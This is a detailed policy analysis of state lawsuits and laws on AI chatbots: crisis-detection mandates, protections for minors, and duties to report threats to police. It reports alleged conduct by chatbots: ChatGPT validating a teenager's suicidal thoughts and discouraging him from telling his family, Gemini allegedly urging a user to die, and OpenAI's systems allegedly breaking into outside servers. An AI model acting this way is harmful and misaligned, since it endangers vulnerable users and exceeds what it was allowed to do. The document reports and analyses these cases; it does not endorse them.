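On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona's are Republicans. The states allege that OpenAI won users' trust by designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states are suing under consumer protection law and for public nuisance. Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting data from teenagers and children.

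The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award civil penalties and damages. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it shows they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No state has enacted such a limit. If these attorneys general won on every request, OpenAI would face tighter restrictions on developing models than California, New York or Illinois has imposed by statute.

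OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many competitors lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, before the suits. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate that version. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, and the states say it is far from clear that the current product is safer.

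The company has defended itself more fully in private lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts agree, Florida's product liability claims could fail. The deception claims would probably survive, because they concern what OpenAI told customers.

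The eight cases are still at an early stage. Counting Florida's suit and the one California filed in November over rogue AI agents, at least ten states are suing OpenAI.

### Waiting for harm

Supporters of using general law argue that it already covers AI. "No law has an AI exemption," as EPIC puts it. Under this approach, legislators don't have to predict which models will be dangerous or keep a computing threshold up to date, and companies that cause no harm have no forms to file. McCay argued similarly against HB 286, pointing out that fire, cars and the internet hadn't ruined society.

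Attorneys general can also learn a lot without a reporting mandate. In June 2026, New York's Letitia James subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states for records on advertising, how ChatGPT keeps users engaged, and its treatment of minors and older people (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The three frontier laws don't require reports on most of these subjects. Lawsuits can also be expensive enough to change a company's behavior. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims from nearly every state.

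The main objection is that regulators learn of dangers too late. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and no state sued the company until June 2026. The Meta settlement came about three years after 42 attorneys general sued the company. Money can't undo a death, and the damage from a catastrophe that killed thousands might be more than any company could pay.

General law works best when a product visibly harms many people, because their complaints accumulate. It is much weaker against a rare disaster or a model the public hasn't seen. Texans can't complain about a system they don't know exists, and TRAIGA bars the attorney general from seeking penalties over a system nobody has deployed. After OpenAI's security breach, a coalition of attorneys general had to write to the company for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding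 Transparency From OpenAI*.

Reporting mandates have done little better so far, since California's didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. They also can't help when a company doesn't know about a problem. Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that Florida alleges OpenAI's systems broke into outside servers and government websites "sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge". To catch such incidents, a law would have to make developers monitor their models closely and report what they find.

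Lawsuits also tend to produce rules for one company at a time. Meta's settlement didn't bind its competitors, and an order against OpenAI wouldn't bind Google or Anthropic. Florida wants a county-level trial court to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail for models used around the world. The judge can hear experts from both sides, but has no technical agency to check whether OpenAI complies and no statute that defines a safe model.

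## Twelve states' companion chatbot laws: detecting users in crisis

Unlike lawsuits under general law, companion chatbot laws require companies to respond to a user in crisis during the conversation. Each law requires a protocol for recognizing when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and referring them to help. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with such laws as of September 1: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

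Two of those states have since added a second law. On September 10, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. On October 28, Governor Hochul signed a New York law that bans a dozen chatbot features for minors. That makes fourteen laws in twelve states. This count excludes narrower statutes, such as Maine's disclosure rule and Utah's law on mental health chatbots. Brennen's higher figure of 14 states also included laws that were merely similar. More may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum is tracking about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and one of them, Michigan's SB 760, has passed one chamber.

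Some published lists get the dates wrong. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) says twelve states enacted these laws in the first half of 2026, but it names only eleven. California and New York had also passed their first such laws in 2025. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives November 5, 2025, as the effective date of New York's law. Hawaii's law was in force by September 2026, and the other nine states' laws take effect in 2027.

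SB 1119 seems to leave a six-month gap in California's chatbot protections for minors. It deletes the duties that SB 243, the state's first chatbot law, created for users known to be minors, such as reminders to take a break. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) gives SB 1119's effective date as January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July 1. The crisis protocol, which protects users of all ages, stays in force throughout.

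### How a duty to refer becomes a duty to monitor

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must refer a user to a crisis line "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The bill doesn't mention scanning conversations, but a company can't know in advance which users will express these things, so in practice it has to check everyone's messages.

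Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires "evidence-based methods for detecting input from the user" that shows suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent. Washington requires only "reasonable methods", which gives companies more freedom in how they detect such input.

Either the chatbot itself or a separate program judges whether a message suggests a crisis. If it does, the service shows a number or link for help, such as the national 988 lifeline, and the chatbot must avoid saying anything that encourages self-harm. A system that reads one message at a time will often misjudge both "This exam is killing me," which is almost always harmless, and a teenager's question about who would look after her dog, which may signal a crisis.

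Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the law doesn't define this additional intervention. Since Oregon's law refers to intervention by the chatbot, it doesn't oblige a company to call the police.

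Escalation makes monitoring more intrusive because the system must keep a record of the earlier referral, at least for the length of the conversation, to detect that a user "continues" to express suicidal thoughts. If the user comes back the next day, the company can connect the two conversations only if it has stored sensitive information about the user's mental state.

A few laws extend detection to other dangers. Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats of harm to others, according to MultiState, and Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. Gluck doubts that companies can easily separate harmful statements about eating from ordinary health questions. Someone who asks how to eat 1,200 calories a day may be following a doctor's advice or seriously ill.

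### What the laws cover

Seven states limit their laws to chatbots that behave in human-like ways and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The other five (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. In the table, "relationship" and "conversation" stand for these two definitions. All twelve states except Hawaii exempt chatbots with business uses or other narrow functions, such as answering questions about a video game.

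| State | First law starts | Definition | Reminders that the chatbot is AI | Age estimation | Added crisis duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2026 | Relationship | Every 3 hours for minors; new rules in 2027 | From 2027, unless every user gets minors' protections | Parent notice or direct crisis link for minors, from July 2027 |
| Colorado | 2027 | Conversation | Every 3 hours | Yes | Escalation |
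| Connecticut | 2027 | Conversation | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | No | Violence against others |
| Georgia | 2027 | Relationship | Every 3 hours | Where sexual content is a risk | Escalation; eating disorders |
| Hawaii | 2026 | Relationship | Not given | No | — |
| Idaho | July 1, 2027 | Conversation | Every 3 hours for minors | No | — |
| Iowa | 2027 | Conversation | Every 3 hours | No | — |
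| Nebraska | July 1, 2027 | Conversation | Every 3 hours for minors | No | — |
| New York | November 5, 2025 | Relationship | Every 3 hours | From 2027 | — |
| Oregon | January 1, 2027 | Relationship | Every 3 hours for minors | No | Escalation |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Relationship | Every 3 hours | No | Violence against others |
| Washington | January 1, 2027 | Relationship | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | No | Eating disorders |

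SB 243 probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. The statute requires only that a chatbot be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", though Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* describes the law as covering a narrow category of chatbots "designed to engage users" socially or emotionally. The exemption for productivity tools applies only to bots with no other use. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, names ChatGPT and Gemini as systems that can be companion chatbots.

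If that reading is right, SB 243 is a broad mandate, since it requires ongoing monitoring and reports to a state office. Oregon's law is much less likely to be one. It covers only systems designed to simulate companionship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that never brings up feelings on its own could fall outside it.

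California, Oregon and Washington let injured users sue. In California and Oregon, users who win can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, and in March the bills in Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa did the same, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Private lawsuits give companies a reason to make their detectors oversensitive. A missed warning sign could lead to a claim over a death, while showing an unnecessary link to a crisis line does the company almost no harm. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* therefore advises companies to check who is liable for detection failures under their vendor contracts.

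### Stricter rules for minors

Ten of the twelve states gave minors extra protection in their first companion chatbot laws. New York did so in its second, leaving Rhode Island as the only exception. Most of the laws apply these rules when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Washington's law also applies them when a chatbot is "directed to minors", a phrase the law doesn't define. Under these standards, a company that never asks about age may owe a child fewer protections than one that does.

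California's SB 1119 removes that advantage. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Apps will mostly receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system. For people using a web browser, California's proposed rules would allow methods such as facial analysis and government ID, but not a user's own statement of age.

Colorado requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Its attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, and Eichen and Leong conclude from them that largely the same techniques will satisfy both states. A company could then build one system for both, although the final rules might differ.

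SB 1119, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), goes well beyond SB 243. By default, minors may chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not use earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions or using excessive flattery.

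When a company determines that a minor poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, SB 1119 requires at least one of two responses:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this would risk serious harm to the child
- give the child a way to connect directly with 988 or a similar crisis line

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the direct crisis link is enough under the statute, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that companies will have to alert parents. If a company knows that a minor has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. Once it has sent an alert, or knows of such a death or injury, it must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

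Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that New York's second law, which focuses on chatbot behavior, bars chatbots from suggesting to minors that the chatbots are real people with emotions, flattering minors or encouraging secrecy. Gluck told Levy that several categories were so broad that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A tutoring chatbot shouldn't be penalized for praising a correct answer, but the law may not clearly define where flattery starts.

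LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York will require companies to offer several age-check methods, including one that doesn't need government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each. Governor Hochul also said chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health. But California will require companies to keep some of that information. Unless New York's law has an exception for safety records, a company serving both states will need different storage rules for each.

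Most states require reasonable measures to prevent certain harmful responses, but Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues note that Connecticut's list of these interactions is longer than other states' and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

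The difference could be large. If a chatbot produces a forbidden response to a minor in one of every 100,000 test conversations, its developer has a good argument that it took reasonable measures. But the tests also show that the chatbot is capable of the response, and they make later failures foreseeable. Read literally, Connecticut's rule could keep most general-purpose chatbots away from minors, since a persistent user can get a language model to say almost anything. It could also discourage companies from testing. A court may well read the rule less strictly.

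California considered much the same rule in 2025. AB 1064 would have prohibited offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. Newsom vetoed it and promised another bill, which became SB 1119. OpenAI supported SB 1119, and the state senate approved the final version 39–0.

Arizona's legislature passed HB 2311, a Republican-sponsored companion chatbot bill, but Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it in mid-2026. Arizona therefore has no companion chatbot law to use in its suit against OpenAI. The bill's March version resembled several other states' laws, with reminders every three hours for minors and enforcement by the attorney general.

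### California's annual report

From July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires every company that offers a companion chatbot in California to report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which belongs to the state's public health department. The report has three parts:

- the number of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
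- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

The report may contain nothing else, and the statute specifically bars identifiers and personal information about users. The state therefore won't receive anyone's conversations, or learn users' ages or what happened to them afterwards. The office will publish data from the reports on its website. The first reports will cover 2026, so companies need records from January of that year onward. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that companies will have to log referrals accurately to produce the total.

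California legislators weakened the reporting requirement in SB 243 before passing the bill. The Legislature's *SB 243*, an analysis of an earlier draft, describes a report on how often companies detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up the subject itself. The public could have learned something about chatbots' failures from the second figure. The final law still requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which may be left over from the draft, but companies don't have to report what they measure.

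The published totals will be hard to compare. A company with 10,000 referrals might have a million users or a hundred million, and the report doesn't include the number of users. A rising total could mean that more users are in danger, that the company has improved its detection, or that it has started sending crisis links to people who don't need them.

Colorado also requires companies to report annually to a public official, its attorney general. Oregon and Washington make companies publish their referral totals instead. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* describes this as a deliberate change from California's model. Oregon's bill originally directed the reports to the Oregon Health Authority, and Baker Botts still names that agency as the recipient. But the enacted text only requires companies to post a report on a public website by December 31 each year.

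The first referral totals from Washington and Oregon may be confusing. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* says it is unclear whether companies should count referrals they made before the law took effect. In Oregon, a report published in December 2027 would cover 2026, when the state's law didn't yet require any referrals.

SB 1119 will give California more useful information. By January 1, 2029, companies that let minors use their chatbots must have an independent audit that documents how they tested whether their safeguards work. The attorney general will receive a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public will get only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

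### How well detection works, and what it costs in privacy

One safety argument for these laws is that many people confide in chatbots. The Assembly committee reports that about half of teenagers have used companion chatbots and 11% use them daily. It also cites OpenAI data suggesting that roughly 560,000 of the company's weekly users may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports of chatbots that encouraged eating disorders or told children to keep secrets from their families.

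Several families have sued over deaths they link to chatbots. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. The courts haven't established these facts, but the complaint quotes conversations in detail. In the last conversation, ChatGPT told him that it knew what he was asking and kept answering. If the transcript is accurate, the chatbot detected the danger but responded terribly.

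That suggests detection alone won't prevent such deaths. Rules on what a chatbot may say after a warning sign probably matter more, and so does a company's ability to act on what it finds. OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user's posts about gun violence in 2025, and the company banned her account. She had opened another by the time she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, according to the committee.

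Detectors also make mistakes, and because few users are in crisis in any given week, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Take a chatbot with a million weekly users, of whom 1,000 express suicidal thoughts. Suppose its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed suicidal thoughts | 900 | 100 |
| Did not | 9,990 | 989,010 |

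In this example, which uses invented error rates, only about one in twelve of the 10,890 flagged users expressed suicidal thoughts, and the detector missed 100 people who did. Companies know or could measure their real error rates, but SB 243 and the Oregon and Washington laws don't require them to publish those rates. If each flagged user got a referral, California's report would show 10,890 referrals but not the 100 people the system missed.

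The privacy objection is that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and these laws make companies look for the most sensitive of those disclosures. Research cited by the committee found that users value chatbots partly because they feel free from judgment and social pressure. A depressed teenager who knows that a parent may receive an alert could stop talking about the depression or move to a service that ignores the law. SB 1119 requires companies to warn minors with linked accounts about such alerts, which is fair to them but may make these reactions more likely.

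The automated check adds fairly little intrusion, because a chatbot has to process every message to answer it anyway, and showing a crisis link doesn't require anyone else to read the conversation. The intrusion is much greater when a company stores a record that a user seemed suicidal, lets employees review the messages or informs a parent. These steps also make false alarms much more harmful. An unneeded link is a minor annoyance, but a mistaken message to a parent could expose a secret or start a family crisis.

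The case for automatic referrals is therefore strong even with imperfect detectors. The case for alerting other people is much weaker, at least until companies show how often their detectors are wrong. SB 1119 partly reflects this difference by limiting parent alerts to credible and imminent threats and letting companies offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead. But its three-year storage rule applies only after an alert or a known death or serious injury, so a company that offers the crisis line instead of an alert doesn't have to keep the conversation unless it learns of a death or serious injury.

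## Reporting users' threats to the police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, OpenAI's automated system had flagged posts in which she described scenarios of gun violence, and about a dozen employees then reviewed them. The company debated internally and decided not to tell the police.

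According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The company concluded that the posts didn't meet this threshold and contacted the authorities only after the shooting. Canadian law would have allowed an earlier report but didn't require one. Van Dort finds that the same would have been true under American law.

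OpenAI's first meeting with Canadian officials, in February, produced no substantial new safety measures. Diab's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* lists several assurances that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave Canada's AI minister in early March. The company would set up a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, consult privacy, mental health and policing experts on how it handles "high-risk cases", and re-examine old cases under its new protocols. OpenAI made these promises only to the Canadian government, and no statute required it to keep them.

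### No state requires a report

As of early December 2026, no US state appears to require AI providers to report users' violent threats to the police. The crisis protocols in the twelve states with companion chatbot laws are meant to connect users with help. In March, the Future of Privacy Forum's bill tracker listed bills that had passed at least one legislative chamber. The tracker had a label for emergency reports to law enforcement, but none of the listed bills carried it.

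California's AB 1988 came fairly close to requiring such reports. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a duty to monitor companion chatbot conversations for "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Companies would have to judge these statements in context rather than by keywords alone.

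After the first such statement, the chatbot would warn the user and display the 988 crisis line. After a second statement within 72 hours, it would stop responding until an employee or agent of the company had reviewed the conversation, chosen a course of action and documented the reasons. This requirement would have been new, since no enacted state law sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*.

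Under AB 1988, the reviewer could notify the authorities but wouldn't have to. The committee's analysis mentions no deadline for the review and no immunity for a company that reports someone by mistake. A user who announced a shooting once and then closed the app would never reach a human reviewer. CalMatters lists an Assembly floor discussion of the bill on May 21, and there is no sign that the bill became law.

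Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro asked in his 2026 budget address for a law requiring companies to detect when children mention self-harm or violence against others (City & State PA, 2026). The state senate then passed SB 1090, which one supporter said would connect users who show signs of self-harm to crisis resources.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has complained most directly about companies' failure to alert the police. Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. In the hours and minutes before the attack, he asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Uthmeier argues that these questions should have prompted an alert to the police, who could then have made "their own criminal threat assessment" (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties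 for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*).

In April 2026, Uthmeier's office began issuing subpoenas for OpenAI's policies and training materials, dating back to March 2024, on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime and that the company had given the police information about the suspect's account after the shooting (WYSU, 2026). The legislation Uthmeier proposed in September would punish companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes, which is different from making them report users. Legislators can't consider it before March unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session, according to CBS News.

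New York University's Center on Technology Policy has proposed a policy closer to a reporting mandate. *Between 988 and 911*, a summary from the Social Science Research Council, describes a system in which companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities after human review. Companies would keep their discretion over content that is worrying but not clearly illegal.

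| Proposal | Trigger | Consequence for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1988 | Second statement of intent to harm oneself or others within 72 hours | Must pause the chatbot until a person reviews the case; may tell the authorities | On the Assembly floor in May 2026; apparently not law |
| Pennsylvania SB 1090 | Signs of self-harm | Must connect the user to crisis resources | Passed the Senate; not law as of September 1, 2026 |
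| Florida attorney general's plan | Chatbot contributes to a crime | Fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring, possible suspension of business | Not drafted as of September 2026 |
| New York University framework | Credible, specific and imminent threat | Must refer the case after human review | Policy proposal, not a bill |

Some advocates want states to move in the opposite direction. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model for state legislators, would stop companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant. Without an exception for emergencies, this rule would prohibit the kind of report that Canadian officials wish OpenAI had made. EPIC also supports New Jersey's A5607, which EPIC's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* describes as based on a model bill.

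### Duties on therapists, technicians and online services

The best-known American duty to act on a threat arose from a murder in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar, judged him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

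Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or ought to conclude, that a patient is likely to attack a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. California wrote the principle into statute in 1985. Therapists there now meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the intended victim and the police.

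Most states have since adopted some version of the rule. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four that do neither. Ten of the states that recognize a duty base it on court decisions, so a court could in principle extend the duty to AI companies before any legislature acted.

Such a court would have to overcome some large differences. A therapist has professional training and usually knows a lot about the patient's life. Poddar's victim could also be identified, while many violent conversations with a chatbot have no identifiable target. Later courts have disagreed about how closely the danger must relate to a particular person.

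Laws on child sexual abuse images come closer to requiring technology companies to report users. Federal law requires online services to report apparent abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of them. A company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer. The maximum fines are higher for later violations.

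The statute doesn't require companies to search for these images or monitor their users, and it largely lets companies decide what to include in each report. Van Dort says they must include the complete communication, but the statute lists it among the things a company may include at its discretion.

Several states put a similar duty on people who repair computers. In South Carolina, a technician who sees an image of a child engaged in sexual conduct while working on a computer must give the police the name and address of the owner or of whoever had the machine. Anyone who complies is immune from civil liability for the report. Texas requires computer technicians to report such images immediately. Technicians need little judgment to follow these laws because the illegal image is on the screen in front of them.

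Van Dort would build a threat-reporting law on the federal model. Companies would send content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat to a tipline, and outside experts would decide whether to involve the police. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is less clear that a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

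The comparison with abuse images has a serious weakness. Possessing such an image is normally a crime, and software can match many files against a database of known images. A violent sentence is usually legal, and its meaning depends on who wrote it and why, since a novelist and a murderer could type the same words.

### What federal law lets a company disclose

A state that wants reports must also take into account the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a federal law that generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents. A company may, however, give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's policy on police requests uses nearly the same words.

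The federal exception is broader than the threshold OpenAI applied to Van Rootselaar. Congress removed the word "immediate" from the exception in 2002, so a company has to believe that the danger is an emergency that can't wait, but not that violence is about to happen. OpenAI might have been allowed to report an American user in the same position if its staff had believed there was such a danger.

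A state could require companies to make the reports that this federal exception permits, but no others. If a state required companies to report every violent statement within 72 hours, a company that didn't consider a statement an emergency would have to break either the state law or the federal one, and federal law would prevail. A law that punished companies for missing threats they should have recognized would raise a similar problem, because the federal exception depends on what the company actually believed.

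The exception also covers only some of the people a company might want to warn. A user in Ohio might tell a chatbot on Monday that he has bought a gun and will kill his former girlfriend, whom he names, on Friday. Software flags the message and an employee finds it credible. If the act applies, the company may tell the police, but the emergency exception doesn't let it disclose the message to the woman. Even a short warning would probably reveal the substance of what he wrote, which the act treats as part of the message's contents. California's rule for therapists has them notify both the victim and the police, and a state that copied it for chatbot companies could conflict with federal law by requiring them to warn the victim.

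Van Dort's tipline might face the same obstacle. Congress wrote a separate exception for reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but a private panel of threat experts would have no such exception. A state agency would fit the emergency exception better, but companies could send it only cases they already believed were emergencies. They would need some other legal basis to send it doubtful cases, which are the main reason for having experts.

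The act allows a company to disclose a message with the consent of the person who sent it, and a company could write such consent into its terms of service. Courts would have to decide whether clicking "agree" counts as consent.

It isn't settled whether the act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services such as email, which carry messages between people, whereas a chatbot's user writes to a system that the company runs. If the company counts as the intended recipient, it can consent to disclosure on its own, much as anyone who receives a letter can show it to the police. The act also protects material that companies hold for customers solely to store or process it, but conversations may not be protected in this way if the company can use them for other purposes, such as training its models.

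If the act does not cover chatbots, states have much more freedom to require reports, and federal law gives users much less protection against voluntary ones. A careful state legislature would write a law that works either way, which in practice means limiting reports to emergencies and allowing them to go only to public authorities.

### When the state orders the search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If a company reads its users' messages for its own reasons and gives what it finds to the police, prosecutors can generally use the evidence. They may not be able to use it if the company was acting as the government's agent.

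In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug and alcohol tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required some tests and strongly encouraged others. The Court upheld the tests because their purpose was railway safety, not ordinary law enforcement. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police. The Court ruled against the hospital because the immediate purpose was to produce evidence for law enforcement, even though the ultimate aim was to get the women into treatment.

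A law that made AI companies search every conversation for threats and report them to the police would resemble the hospital's program more than the railroads'. Its supporters would say they want to prevent murders, not collect evidence, but the Charleston hospital's defenders made a similar argument. Police can act without a warrant in an emergency, but that helps only once someone has found the threat, and it can't easily justify searching millions of conversations in which nobody has reason to suspect danger.

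Federal law on abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find but not to search for them. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the reporting duty alone didn't make AOL a government agent when it scanned its customers' files. States could likewise require AI companies to report only what they discover in their own safety checks.

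That has become harder because the companion chatbot laws already require companies to check users' messages. Connecticut and Rhode Island require them to check for threats against others too. These checks now exist to help users. If Connecticut required companies to report the threats they detect to the police, the state would have ordered both the search and the report, and a defendant could argue that the company was working for the state. The state could reduce this risk by keeping police reports entirely separate from the checks it requires, but companies would probably use the same software for both.

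An employee who reads a threatening conversation before reporting it also gives the police a firmer basis for reading it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's files to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that the police therefore needed a warrant to look at the files. Other appeals courts have been more permissive.

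A constitutional violation wouldn't necessarily stop the police from preventing an attack. It usually means that prosecutors can't use the evidence at trial. Legislators might accept that to prevent a shooting, but some people who were planning one would probably go free.

### A worked example of false alarms

False alarms are likely to be an even bigger problem here than in detecting suicidal users, because far fewer people are planning to kill someone else. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI company has 50 million American users in a given month, and that 100 of them are seriously planning violence and reveal it in their chats. The company's detector catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users.

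The detector classifies 99.99% of users correctly. It flags 90 planners and about 5,000 other people. The share of its reports that are right is:

planners flagged ÷ everyone flagged = 90 ÷ (90 + 5,000) = 1.8%

Only one report in 57 concerns a real planner. To make half of the reports right while still catching 90 planners, the company would have to cut wrong flags from 100 per million users to fewer than two.

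Human review could improve these results a lot. Suppose that reviewers correctly pass on 80% of the flagged planners and reject 95% of the false alarms, and that the police spend ten hours on each report:

| | Detector alone | Detector, then human review |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported | 90 | 72 |
| Other people reported | 5,000 | 250 |
| Share of reports that are right | 1.8% | 22% |
| Planners missed | 10 | 28 |
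| Police hours per month | 50,900 | 3,220 |

At 160 working hours a month, the detector alone would occupy about 318 officers full time. Adding review would reduce that to about 20, but the system would miss 18 more planners, and the company would need about 16 full-time reviewers if each case took half an hour to review.

Whether 72 correct reports justify 250 mistaken ones depends mainly on how the police respond. A phone call might be reasonable given a one-in-five chance of violence, but sending armed officers to someone's door could turn a misunderstanding into a death. OpenAI has raised the risk of police visiting people who may have done nothing illegal. The figures also don't show whether a report would prevent the violence, since the police might find too little evidence to act.

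### Lior's narrow duty

In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, Anat Lior (2026), a law professor at Drexel University, argues for extending a limited form of the Tarasoff principle to AI companies. The duty would arise only after an AI system had flagged a user's behavior and humans had reviewed it, and it could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. A company might sometimes restrict the user's access to the chatbot or alert an emergency contact the user had chosen in advance, instead of calling the police.

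One argument for the duty is that a company with special knowledge of a danger may be the only one able to respond to it. Lior points to Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who took his own life in October 2025. His father's lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged him to die so that he and the chatbot could be together. According to the complaint, Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it. A court could consider whether those flags called for some response without deciding whether Gemini is a defective product.

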